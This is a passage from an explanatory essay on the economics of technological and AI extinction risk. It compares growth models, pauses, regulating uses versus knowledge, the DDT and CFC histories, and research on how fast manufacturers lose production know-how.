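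where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, people always want more consumption too much for this to happen, and catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics.

In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance, from today, of surviving forever is about 65 percent, and jumping ahead by ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of the values were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts.

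The case against a halt depends heavily on knowledge being irreversible, as the same numbers show. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a total risk of about 0.43. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, a halted society would take about 430 years to accumulate that much risk. If the hazard faded by more than about 0.23 percent a year, a rate that halves it every 300 years, the total would never reach 0.43, and the halt would be permanently safer than growth. So stagnation does not make catastrophe inevitable if forgetting, even very slow forgetting, eventually removes all the danger.

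In this model, slow growth is nearly as bad as no growth. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if the technology level grows faster than the fifth power of time. Steady exponential growth meets this condition, but growth by a fixed amount each year does not.

### When acceleration raises the risk

These results apply to an acceleration that brings everything forward equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor of $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, total risk over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

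This could easily happen in practice. Treaties, for example, may take decades to negotiate however quickly laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that helping vaccine research while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise draws on earlier growth models of this kind to argue that safety deserves more weight relative to faster growth as societies get richer.

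The second model also assumes that one planner sets safety policy sensibly. A participant in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The objection is serious because wealth would then pay for weapons as well as safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar problem among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the firms are above or below a cutoff.

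Safety may also never arrive. In an early version of the theory, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research has rapidly diminishing returns. Suppose that in the illustration there is a chance that safety arrives after 50 years, and that otherwise the hazard stays at 0.5 percent forever. Pressing on then gives better odds of surviving 200 years than a halt with no forgetting only if the chance of reaching safety is more than about 74 percent. For 1,000 years the threshold is about 17 percent, and over an unlimited future any chance is enough. The argument for pressing on is therefore much stronger for people who care mainly about the very distant future.

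New technology may also create permanent hazards. If continued development ends with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year instead of zero, it overtakes the halt only after 200 years, and with a hazard of 0.2 percent or more it never does.

The height of the peak in risk also matters. In another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter points out that if today's risk is low and the coming peak is very high, stagnation might be better. For example, if the hazard during the 50 dangerous years were 2 percent instead of 0.5 percent, pressing on would give only a 37 percent chance of survival, and halting would give better odds for 500 years even if no knowledge were lost.

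### Danger from the act of discovery

The danger discussed so far comes from the existing stock of knowledge. Danger may instead come from adding to that stock, as in Bostrom's urn, and a halt removes this kind completely. For example, an experiment might go wrong, or the first version of a new machine might behave unexpectedly.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the risk from developing new technology by making the hazard proportional to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of development. Without any safety policy, the effect of acceleration on total risk depends on $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is 1, doing ten experiments in one year is as risky as doing them over ten years, so speed does not change the total risk. Acceleration raises the total risk if $\zeta$ is above 1 and lowers it if $\zeta$ is below 1.

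Safety policy makes acceleration look better in this model. Once the planner has started giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

$$\zeta<1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}$$

With the values from the simulation, the right-hand side is 5. But this generous result partly reflects an assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like this, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and claim only that policy can affect when acceleration lowers risk.

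If existing technology and new experiments both pose danger, the safest growth rate is usually somewhere between a halt and the fastest possible pace. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high, and they criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, growth can be too fast if the danger of experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

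Suppose society needs 50 discoveries to become safe, existing knowledge carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and making $v$ discoveries a year adds 0.05 percent × $v^2$. With one discovery a year, the chance of reaching safety is 88 percent. With two it is 90 percent, and with four it falls back to 88 percent because the added hazard of the faster pace outweighs the time saved. If existing knowledge carried no hazard, a slower pace would always be safer.

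### If switching off ends the danger

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, journal version 2024) gets a very different answer because stopping is safe in its model. Society runs a powerful AI for $T$ years and then switches it off. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate $g$ and there is a hazard $h$ of extinction. For simplicity, the model treats all of this growth and risk as happening immediately. Survivors then consume $c_0e^{gT}$ forever, where $c_0$ is initial consumption, and face no further danger from the AI.

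Society should keep the AI running until

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{h}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. With growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent, society should therefore continue until the value reaches 10. How long that takes depends heavily on $\gamma$:

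| $\gamma$ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Risk of extinction | Lasting hazard that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% | 0.12% a year |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0.014% a year |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0.007% a year |

If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society should switch the AI off at once in all three cases. Jones describes both hazards as completely made up and doesn't claim to know whether society should stop.

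The last column extends Jones's model beyond what is in his paper. It assumes that building the AI creates a small permanent hazard that remains after the switch-off, for instance because others can copy it, and that society discounts the future by 1 percent a year. When $\gamma$ is 2, a lasting hazard of about one in 7,000 a year is enough to make building the AI a mistake. In this version of Jones's model, irreversible knowledge is therefore a reason not to start. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society has already started, so for them it is a reason to continue.

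Jones finds that an AI that lowers mortality could justify much larger risks than one that only raises growth. In a second model, the risk occurs once, when society adopts the AI. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the AI only raises growth to 10 percent, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If the AI also halves ordinary mortality, the limit rises to 29 percent, because longer lives, unlike additional consumption, keep their value as people get richer.

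Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare building a dangerous AI with not building it, in this case a transformative AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They assume that without it there is no extinction risk from AI, but growth stays at 1.75 percent a year. With it, growth might reach 30 percent. For a $\gamma$ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain at some later date, society should build the AI only if that date were at least 196 years away. If the hazard kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never build it.

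They also consider dangers that exist without AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics. A constant background hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so their method still works if AI leaves that hazard unchanged. AI might reduce the hazard by designing vaccines or increase it by designing pathogens. But they think the risk from AI that doesn't share human goals is far larger than any risk AI could remove. They roughly estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years on average if it faced only natural risks. Nuclear and biological weapons might cut this by a factor of ten or a hundred, while such an AI could cut it to decades.

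Much of the disagreement with Trammell and Aschenbrenner is therefore about how dangerous the world already is. If their simulated hazard of 0.1 percent a year never changed, a catastrophe would occur after 1,000 years on average. The low end of Growiec and Prettner's range is a few thousand years, which implies a smaller hazard and makes a halt look safer. There is little evidence for either figure, since nobody has observed an existential catastrophe.

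The discount rate also matters. In the opening illustration, if nobody forgets anything and survival is all that counts, pressing on is better only if society discounts future years by less than about 0.9 percent a year. At 3 percent, the added safety after 50 years doesn't outweigh the added danger before then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem by asking only about the chance of long-term survival, and readers who care less about long-term survival than they do may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

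### A temporary halt

The argument that a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain assumes a permanent halt, but most people who want a pause are asking for a few years. In the opening illustration, a ten-year halt adds only 0.02 to a total risk of 0.25. Such a halt reduces total risk if society uses the time to build defences that cut the later hazard by more than 8 percent.

Jones's model can also support a pause. After correcting an error in his code, Tom Houlden found that a pause was the best choice for some parameter values in his extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

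*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies how a pause could be useful, using two of Bostrom's terms. "State hazard" is the continuing danger from models that already exist, and "step hazard" is the danger that comes from moving up to a stronger one. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Slowing down without pausing is worse in one respect, because society still takes every step and spends longer in each state.

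In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. The company can put all its computing power into safety first and then follow its original development plan. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can follow that plan with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest to continue safety research.

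In Gan's numerical scenario, a plan of this kind reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent and reduces the value customers receive over five years by 13 percent. The 75 percent is one of the judgements the scenario takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario also assumes that safety research is productive enough; otherwise, reaching the same level of safety could take years longer. Nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the hazard.

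A society that halts can also reduce the danger by changing how it uses what it already knows. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, giving up half of consumption for safety cuts the hazard to a quarter. A halted society that did this would take about 1,700 years, instead of 430, to accumulate as much total risk as a growing one. That is a very large sacrifice, and the remaining hazard would still be permanent. But the calculation assumes that people cut back on everything equally, and governments may be able to control a few dangerous uses with a much smaller sacrifice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating how people use risky technologies. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

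## The case for controlling use instead of knowledge

A country can know how to make something and still not make it. A regulator can therefore control the use of a technology without suppressing the knowledge behind it, by influencing who adopts the technology, where they get the materials and who pays when something goes wrong. On this view, the permanence of knowledge matters less than whether people can stop using a technology that turns out to be harmful.

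### Adopting a technology while waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI. Both improve at fixed rates, the new one faster. The new technology improves whether or not anybody uses it, so the planner in the model cannot control knowledge and decides only which sectors adopt the new technology.

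The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome called a disaster. After a disaster, every sector that still uses the technology suffers continuing damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but it becomes less likely the longer none occurs. This is learning by waiting, because the number of sectors using the technology doesn't affect how quickly people learn whether it is harmful.

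Before the disaster, any sector can switch between the two technologies at any time and at no cost. When the disaster comes, each sector using the new technology has a fixed chance of being stuck with it forever. The others go back to the old technology and suffer no further damage, and sectors that had not adopted the new one suffer none at all. As an example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. If so, the obstacle would be habit and convenience, since teachers would still know how to teach without them.

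A sector should use the new technology if

$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

$Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the qualities of the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ are their growth rates, $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector, $\delta$ measures the damage and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains now. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster will eventually occur, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance of getting stuck. The brackets contain the loss to a stuck sector, which is the output it could have produced with the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds output from the new one.

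If no sector could get stuck, the right side would be zero, and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. If sectors can get stuck, those with the least to lose should adopt first, and the rest should wait until $\mu$ has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman write that gradual adoption "enables greater learning", but in their model the speed of adoption has no effect on learning. Delay helps because fewer sectors are at risk while society is still learning.

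In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent at first, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted get stuck. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Working through the formula gives the following, as long as no disaster has occurred:

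| Year | Remaining chance of disaster | Sectors that should have adopted if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After about year 22, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage to a stuck sector grows along with the technology. At 2.6 percent growth, the loss from being stuck forever is about 71 times the first year's excess of damage over output. At 3.8 percent, it is 500 times that excess, because the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. Faster growth also raises the immediate benefit, so adoption starts sooner, around year 9 instead of year 18, but the greater potential loss soon outweighs this benefit.

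The result holds only if the damage grows forever without anyone finding a remedy and is larger than the sector's output. If the damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption.

The example is also very sensitive to the chance of getting stuck. At the slower growth rate, every sector should have adopted after about 43 years if half of adopting sectors get stuck, but after about 15 years if only one in twenty does. A regulator can therefore safely allow much faster adoption if it can make a technology easier to abandon, for instance by requiring hospitals to keep a working alternative.

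### Taxing or banning particular uses

In this model, firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage they cause. In one version of the example, a firm that causes damage of 4 bears 2, and one that causes damage of 5 bears about 2.2. At the slower growth rate, all sectors adopt within about 31 years instead of 43.

A tax on each sector can correct this. The right tax is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

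$$\tau=\mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

where $\gamma$ is the damage the firm bears itself. For the most harmful sector in the example, the tax starts at about 99 percent of the sector's output, which amounts to a ban. By year 40 it has fallen to about 16 percent, because a disaster has become much less likely.

A single tax rate for all sectors may not work, because it cannot change the order in which they adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Under a uniform tax, the platforms might adopt AI before firms whose mistakes would mostly hurt themselves. A government can change the order by banning the most harmful uses until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms ignore part of the damage, some ban of this kind is always better than no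 regulation, and combining a ban with a tax is better still.

To set the taxes or choose what to ban, a regulator has to know roughly which uses would be most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is a reasonable assumption, and cite the European Union's plan to regulate AI more strictly in high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. This requires less than knowing whether the technology will prove harmful at all, but it still assumes that the harm won't come from a completely unexpected use.

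They also assume that a disaster hurts firms enough to make them want to abandon the technology. This makes abandoning it unrealistically easy, because the only obstacle is the chance of getting stuck, and no profitable industry fights to keep using it.

### Learning only from use

Waiting is a poor policy if harms appear only when people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted. With no adoption, society learns nothing, and with full adoption it learns the truth by the next period.

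In the earlier two-period example, a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and brings 10 per period if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful. If society can stop using it after one period, full adoption is best and is worth 10. Without any learning, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If it can learn and retreat, it should adopt at up to 40 percent, even though it should expect a first-period loss when the chance of harm is above 25 percent.

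If society cannot abandon the technology later, its best choice is to adopt at two-thirds of full scale in the first period. This is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for starting at full scale and 2 for waiting. Being able to abandon the technology therefore more than doubles its expected value to society, although the knowledge is permanent in both cases.

Gans compares this with what he calls "lab learning", the kind in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how the prospect of news changes the amount society should adopt in the first period, compared with when it expects to learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who would adopt without any news.

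| | Society can abandon the technology | Society cannot abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | More | Less for an optimist, possibly more for a pessimist |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The case for delaying a technology is strongest when adoption is irreversible and people can learn about the harms without adopting it. Whether they can depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but Gans doubts that they can show how people will adapt to a technology. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. The opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that harms appear while it is still possible to limit them.

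His argument assumes that society survives the first harm well enough to respond. That is a fair assumption for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs and misinformation, but not for a technology whose first serious accident would be a catastrophe.

Preparation can also make a harm less severe when it appears. Gans suggests storing historical records now with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that forgers cannot later pass off AI-generated documents as old ones. This would work even if everybody knew how to forge documents.

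### Liability after the fact

A government that finds a harm must still decide how to respond. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) compares four policies in a model with two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Again, people discover harm only through use.

Suppose that each improvement to a technology adds 10 to its value and that one technology, already improved once, causes harm of 15. Using it now costs society 5 on balance. After another improvement it would be worth 20, and using it would bring a net gain of 5. The policies then work as follows:

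- A *ban on research* prevents the improvement, but people go on using the existing version and society goes on losing 5.
- A *ban on adoption* ends the harm, but it also gives researchers no reason to improve the technology.
- A *tax of 15* stops people from using the existing version, while leaving researchers a reason to produce a better one.
- *Liability* makes users and suppliers pay for harm after it occurs. It has the same advantages as the tax, and it also makes people more careful about the other technology, whose harm is still unknown.

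Liability has this last advantage because Gans assumes that governments can tax only proven harms. If the untested technology has a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 15, its users can ignore the expected harm of 3 under a tax but must consider it under liability. In his model, liability is therefore at least as good as the tax, which is at least as good as a ban on adoption, and a ban on research is worst.

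A research ban ranks last because it leaves existing products in use. A government that could act on either research or products, but not both, would do better to act on products.

Gans acknowledges that the ranking has limits. If a firm can pay no more than the 10 it gains, it will count the expected harm as 2 instead of 3, so it will still take too much risk. If the harm were more than 20, even the improved version would not be worth using, which strengthens the case for a ban. Liability is also harder to impose in practice than in the model, since somebody has to trace the harm to its source and bring a claim. The threat of liability does little to deter a firm if the harm would kill the people who might have sued.

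### DDT and CFCs

A growth model from 2008 puts the choice between caution and retreat into a longer perspective. Society adopts new technologies without knowing their environmental effects, and it can end up in one of four situations:

- *High growth*: it adopts quickly and abandons technologies that prove harmful.
- *Caution*: it slows the introduction of new technologies to avoid mistakes.
- *No growth*: it stops technological progress to preserve "secondary knowledge", presumably what it has learnt about the side effects of existing technologies.
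- *Collapse*: it adopts quickly and never abandons anything.

With the model's standard values, a far-sighted planner chooses high growth unless the damage is irreversible, in which case the planner chooses caution. A short-sighted planner chooses caution. As in Gans's work, the best policy depends on whether society can undo its mistakes, but liability performs less well in this model because it can make firms too cautious or even stop growth. A pollution tax imposed after a firm has made its profits encourages the firm to abandon a harmful technology but does not make it more careful beforehand.

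The model's examples of rapid adoption followed by abandonment are the insecticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Abandoning them did not require anyone to forget the chemistry. According to Time, chemists had known of DDT since 1873, and in 1939 Paul Müller found that it killed insects, for which he later won a Nobel Prize. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew attention to its environmental effects in 1962. In June 1972, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered an end to nearly all remaining uses, effective December 31.

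But most of the decline in DDT use came before the ban. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* reports that annual use in the United States fell by about 85 percent, from a peak of about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s. It attributes the fall to insect resistance, better pesticides and growing public concern. Over 80 percent of the remaining DDT was used on cotton. The ban therefore ended a practice that farmers were already giving up for their own reasons, which makes DDT weaker evidence for the power of regulation than it first appears.

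The order also did not stop all production. Environmental History's *This Day in History* notes that the order made exceptions for public health, quarantine, a few minor crops, and exports, so American firms could still legally make DDT and sell it abroad. That suited a government that wanted to protect its own environment, but a similar order would not work against a danger that could return from another country.

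Residues fell as well. EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975) reports that the amount of DDT Americans ate each day fell by 86 percent between 1970 and 1973. The concentration in their body fat fell more slowly, by about a quarter between 1971 and 1973.

CFCs are better evidence that a government can deliberately end the use of a technology. Chemists discovered in 1974 that these gases could destroy ozone, and countries have almost eliminated their use under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Gans notes that regulation moved users to alternatives that were more expensive at the time and encouraged research to improve them. CFC-11 emissions later rose, but the increase was small compared with the overall decline.

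### Why late control is difficult

Thirteen years passed between the discovery that CFCs could destroy ozone and the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and the worldwide ban on producing CFC-11 came 23 years after that. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Regulators can easily change a technology's course early in its development, but they don't learn what harm it will do until too many people have an interest in keeping it.

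Parson explains how this happens in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. The benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and be spread across everyone. Companies and customers who depend on the technology then resist controls. When scientists discover a new kind of harm, as they did with DDT and CFCs, honest scientific disagreement also gets mixed up with arguments from people who stand to lose money.

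Collingridge describes a lock-in of interests, which differs from irreversible knowledge. A car company that opposes pollution limits has money and votes on its side, but it is still possible to build cleaner cars and the public can still travel by train. Governments can compensate such opponents, outvote them or wait until a substitute makes them indifferent. These measures may be enough to make people stop building bombs, even though they would still know how.

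Greenhouse gases show that better information does not remove this kind of lock-in. Parson points out that scientists had understood the basic mechanism of warming for more than a century and that they had confirmed its potential importance two or three decades before it reached the political agenda. He attributes most of the later controversy to material and ideological interests.

Ignorance of the alternatives can still contribute to lock-in. Gans's example is nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer, but the American navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies built on that work. By the time people worried about safety, the other designs had fallen far behind. To prevent this, a government could pay for research on alternatives before it knows whether it will need them, which would add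 to knowledge instead of restricting it.

Late control has also often been easier than the dilemma suggests. Parson thinks that industrial democracies have controlled many environmental and safety risks remarkably well. Supporters of regulation often lose at first, but as an industry grows, its pollution becomes harder to dismiss, engineers show that cleaner methods are affordable, and control tends to catch up. As Parson acknowledges, this pattern counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

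Acemoglu and Lensman treat the chance of getting stuck as a constant. If Collingridge is right, it should rise the longer a sector uses a technology and the more money people invest in it. Regulators who plan to rely on controlling use would then have a further reason to slow early adoption and to settle the conditions for withdrawal before an industry is large enough to oppose them.

### When controlling use is enough

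Controlling the use of a technology works best when regulators can detect that use. CFCs leave traces in the air, so scientists could detect illegal production from far away. Control is also easier when a technology needs scarce inputs or large facilities. Parson credits the good safety record of civil nuclear power partly to the small number of plants and the competence of the organisations that run them. Nuclear disarmament would likewise depend heavily on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Substitutes also help because fewer people then want to break the rules, as happened when better pesticides replaced DDT.

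Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, also assume that harm is proportional to use, which favours controlling use. A ban that prevents 99 percent of use would then prevent about 99 percent of the harm. The assumption is roughly true of CFCs, where a small illegal producer does little damage and governments have time to respond.

A ban that leaves even a few users is not enough if one of them can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 people could use a technology to destroy a city, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 63 percent a year. If a ban stops 990 of them, the chance falls to about 1 percent a year, but over a century that again adds up to about 63 percent. The ban only gains time, and the value of that time depends on whether the remaining users forget what they know or society finds a defence.

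Bostrom's imaginary easy-to-make bomb is the extreme case, since it needs no scarce inputs and nobody could see it being built. Cheap biotechnology may come closer to this than nuclear weapons do. Around 2016, Parson noted that gene-editing kits were starting to sell for about $200, though their capabilities were still limited. If thousands of hobbyists could create dangerous microbes at home, he sees only two broad options: intervening earlier, in research and in the distribution of dangerous capabilities, or hoping for the best. He is willing to consider restricting some research, which goes further than controlling use. A government that restricted research would have to act before it knew much about the harm, which is the difficulty that Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits address. It would also have to persuade other countries to hold back.

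## How fast industrial know-how fades and what recovery costs

A ban that leaves a few capable users only gains time, and that time is more useful if those users lose their skill while it lasts. Economists have measured how fast organisations lose practical skill in shipyards, aircraft factories and pizza stores. Their estimates range from losing almost all of it within months to possibly losing none. But these estimates are based on the labour or money needed to make a product, not on whether anyone can still make it, so a high rate of loss does not mean that a technology is about to disappear.

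### Experience that fades

Manufacturers usually need less labour per unit as they make more units. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, traces the best-known version of this rule to a 1936 study of aircraft factories, which led engineers to expect labour per plane to fall by 20 percent each time total output doubled. In symbols,

$$L = aE^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the labour that one unit takes, $a$ is the labour for the first unit, $E$ is the firm's production experience, and $b$ measures how strongly experience reduces labour. In the simplest version, $E$ counts everything the firm has ever made. It can then stand still but never fall, like the knowledge stock in Romer's model.

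Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) let experience fade:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $q_{t-1}$ is last month's output and $\delta$ is the monthly retention rate, which is one minus the forgetting rate. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.96 and a firm makes two planes a month. Its experience settles at 50, because each month it loses 2 (4 percent of 50) and gains 2 from the new planes. If the firm stops production, its experience falls to 48 after a month and to about 31 after a year.

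Forgetting is very hard to detect while output is steady. Benkard points out that the same records might fit a 20 percent fall in labour per doubling with no forgetting, or a 25 percent fall with 5 percent forgetting. Growth statistics have the same problem, since they show only the net change in knowledge. Useful estimates must therefore come from firms whose output rose and fell a lot.

*Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) shows that forgetting does more to competition between firms than cancel out some of their learning. A modeller therefore can't represent forgetting simply by assuming that firms learn more slowly, even when the records don't distinguish the two.

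### Ships, pizzas and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple applied their equation to Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by the researcher Hidalgo, which puts their estimate at a loss of 15 to 25 percent of a yard's experience a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14 percent of its experience left after a year.

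Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting, which he thinks "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary in which Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent, but at 3 percent it would take nearly two years. Thompson is more sceptical about forgetting than either figure suggests, perhaps because he tried several forms of the learning curve.

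The fastest estimated rate of forgetting comes from a study of pizza stores. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) used a year and a half of weekly data from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania. Costs fell as the stores gained experience, but by their estimate only about 47 percent of that experience survived from one month to the next. Taken literally, a store that closed for a year would keep about one part in 8,000 of its experience. Its staff would still know how to make pizza, but they would have lost whatever had made the kitchen slightly cheaper to run.

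Benkard's estimate for the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body airliner, is a retention rate of 96 percent a month. Converting all four estimates to a common scale gives the following:

| Product | Experience kept each month | Left after a year without production | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 75–85% | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
| Liberty ships, re-estimate as Hidalgo reports it | 94–97% | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
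| Pizza | 47% | 0.01% | 4 weeks |
| L-1011 | 96% | 61% | 17 months |

The two estimates for Liberty ships differ widely, although they concern the same industry in the same war. Regulators have no standard rate to look up. A later review, *Organizational forgetting Part I* (2020), describes the research as fragmented across fields and methods.

### An airliner that became harder to build

The L-1011 is the most informative of these cases because Lockheed recorded the labour for individual planes while its output varied from 4 to 42 a year. It built 250 planes between 1970 and 1984. At first, labour per plane fell much as the learning curve predicts. Plane 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. Labour per plane then rose to a second peak with plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, when output had recovered from a slump in air travel.

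Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner is a well-documented case of a civilian manufacturer slowing almost to a stop and then trying to expand again, though the line never closed. Lockheed still had its factories and had already built well over a hundred planes, yet it needed more labour per plane than it had several years earlier. The newest version, the L-1011-500, became less efficient to build for about two years after its introduction, even as output increased.

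Benkard found that the simple learning curve left roughly two-fifths of the variation in labour unexplained. Including forgetting cut this to less than a tenth. A strike in late 1977, when Lockheed was building few planes anyway, did not account for the later rise in labour. The cost of changing the pace of production did not account for it either, once he allowed for forgetting.

Rising costs may also lead a firm to build fewer planes, so cause and effect could run the other way. Benkard therefore used changes in world output, oil prices and other outside conditions, which affected demand for airliners or the price of inputs but did not depend on the productivity of Lockheed's workers.

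Benkard also mentions another Lockheed aircraft, the P-3 naval patrol plane, whose production the company relocated twice. The first move, in the middle of a production run, was "disastrous", but the second, between two runs, had little effect. Perhaps a firm can protect its experience by planning a break properly, or perhaps most of the experience had already gone by the end of the earlier run, so there was little left to lose. He gives no cost figures to help choose between these explanations.

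### What can look like forgetting

An organisation can lose experience when workers leave or change jobs, even if nobody forgets anything. When Lockheed cut production, it laid workers off, and when it expanded again, it often could not get the same people back. Its contract with the machinists' union added to the problem by letting senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up and take junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs. A single vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes, each requiring someone to be retrained.

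For a regulator, it matters whether a skill has left the person or only the firm, because a laid-off engineer who can still do the work might do it for another company or another country. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance companies and their workers to separate the effect of staff turnover from the decay of individual skills. They found that the decay of skills was sizable, so turnover explains only part of the forgetting. But treating ambulance patients is a different kind of skill from designing a dangerous technology, and the rate of decay may differ.

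A change of product can also look like forgetting. The L-1011-500 had a shorter fuselage and fewer doors, and the first one took about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the older type would have. If Benkard ignores this difference, his estimate of the share of experience retained after a year falls from 61 to 55 percent. The effect may be larger in shipbuilding, which could help explain why Thompson found so little forgetting once he controlled for the mix of ships.

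Losing a supplier would also raise costs, but Benkard's figures could not show this directly because they cover only work done by Lockheed California and exclude subcontracted parts such as the complete wing. The amount of subcontracting stayed the same throughout, so subcontracting probably does not explain the rise in labour. After a complete shutdown, however, finding a new wing supplier might be the most expensive part of restarting production.

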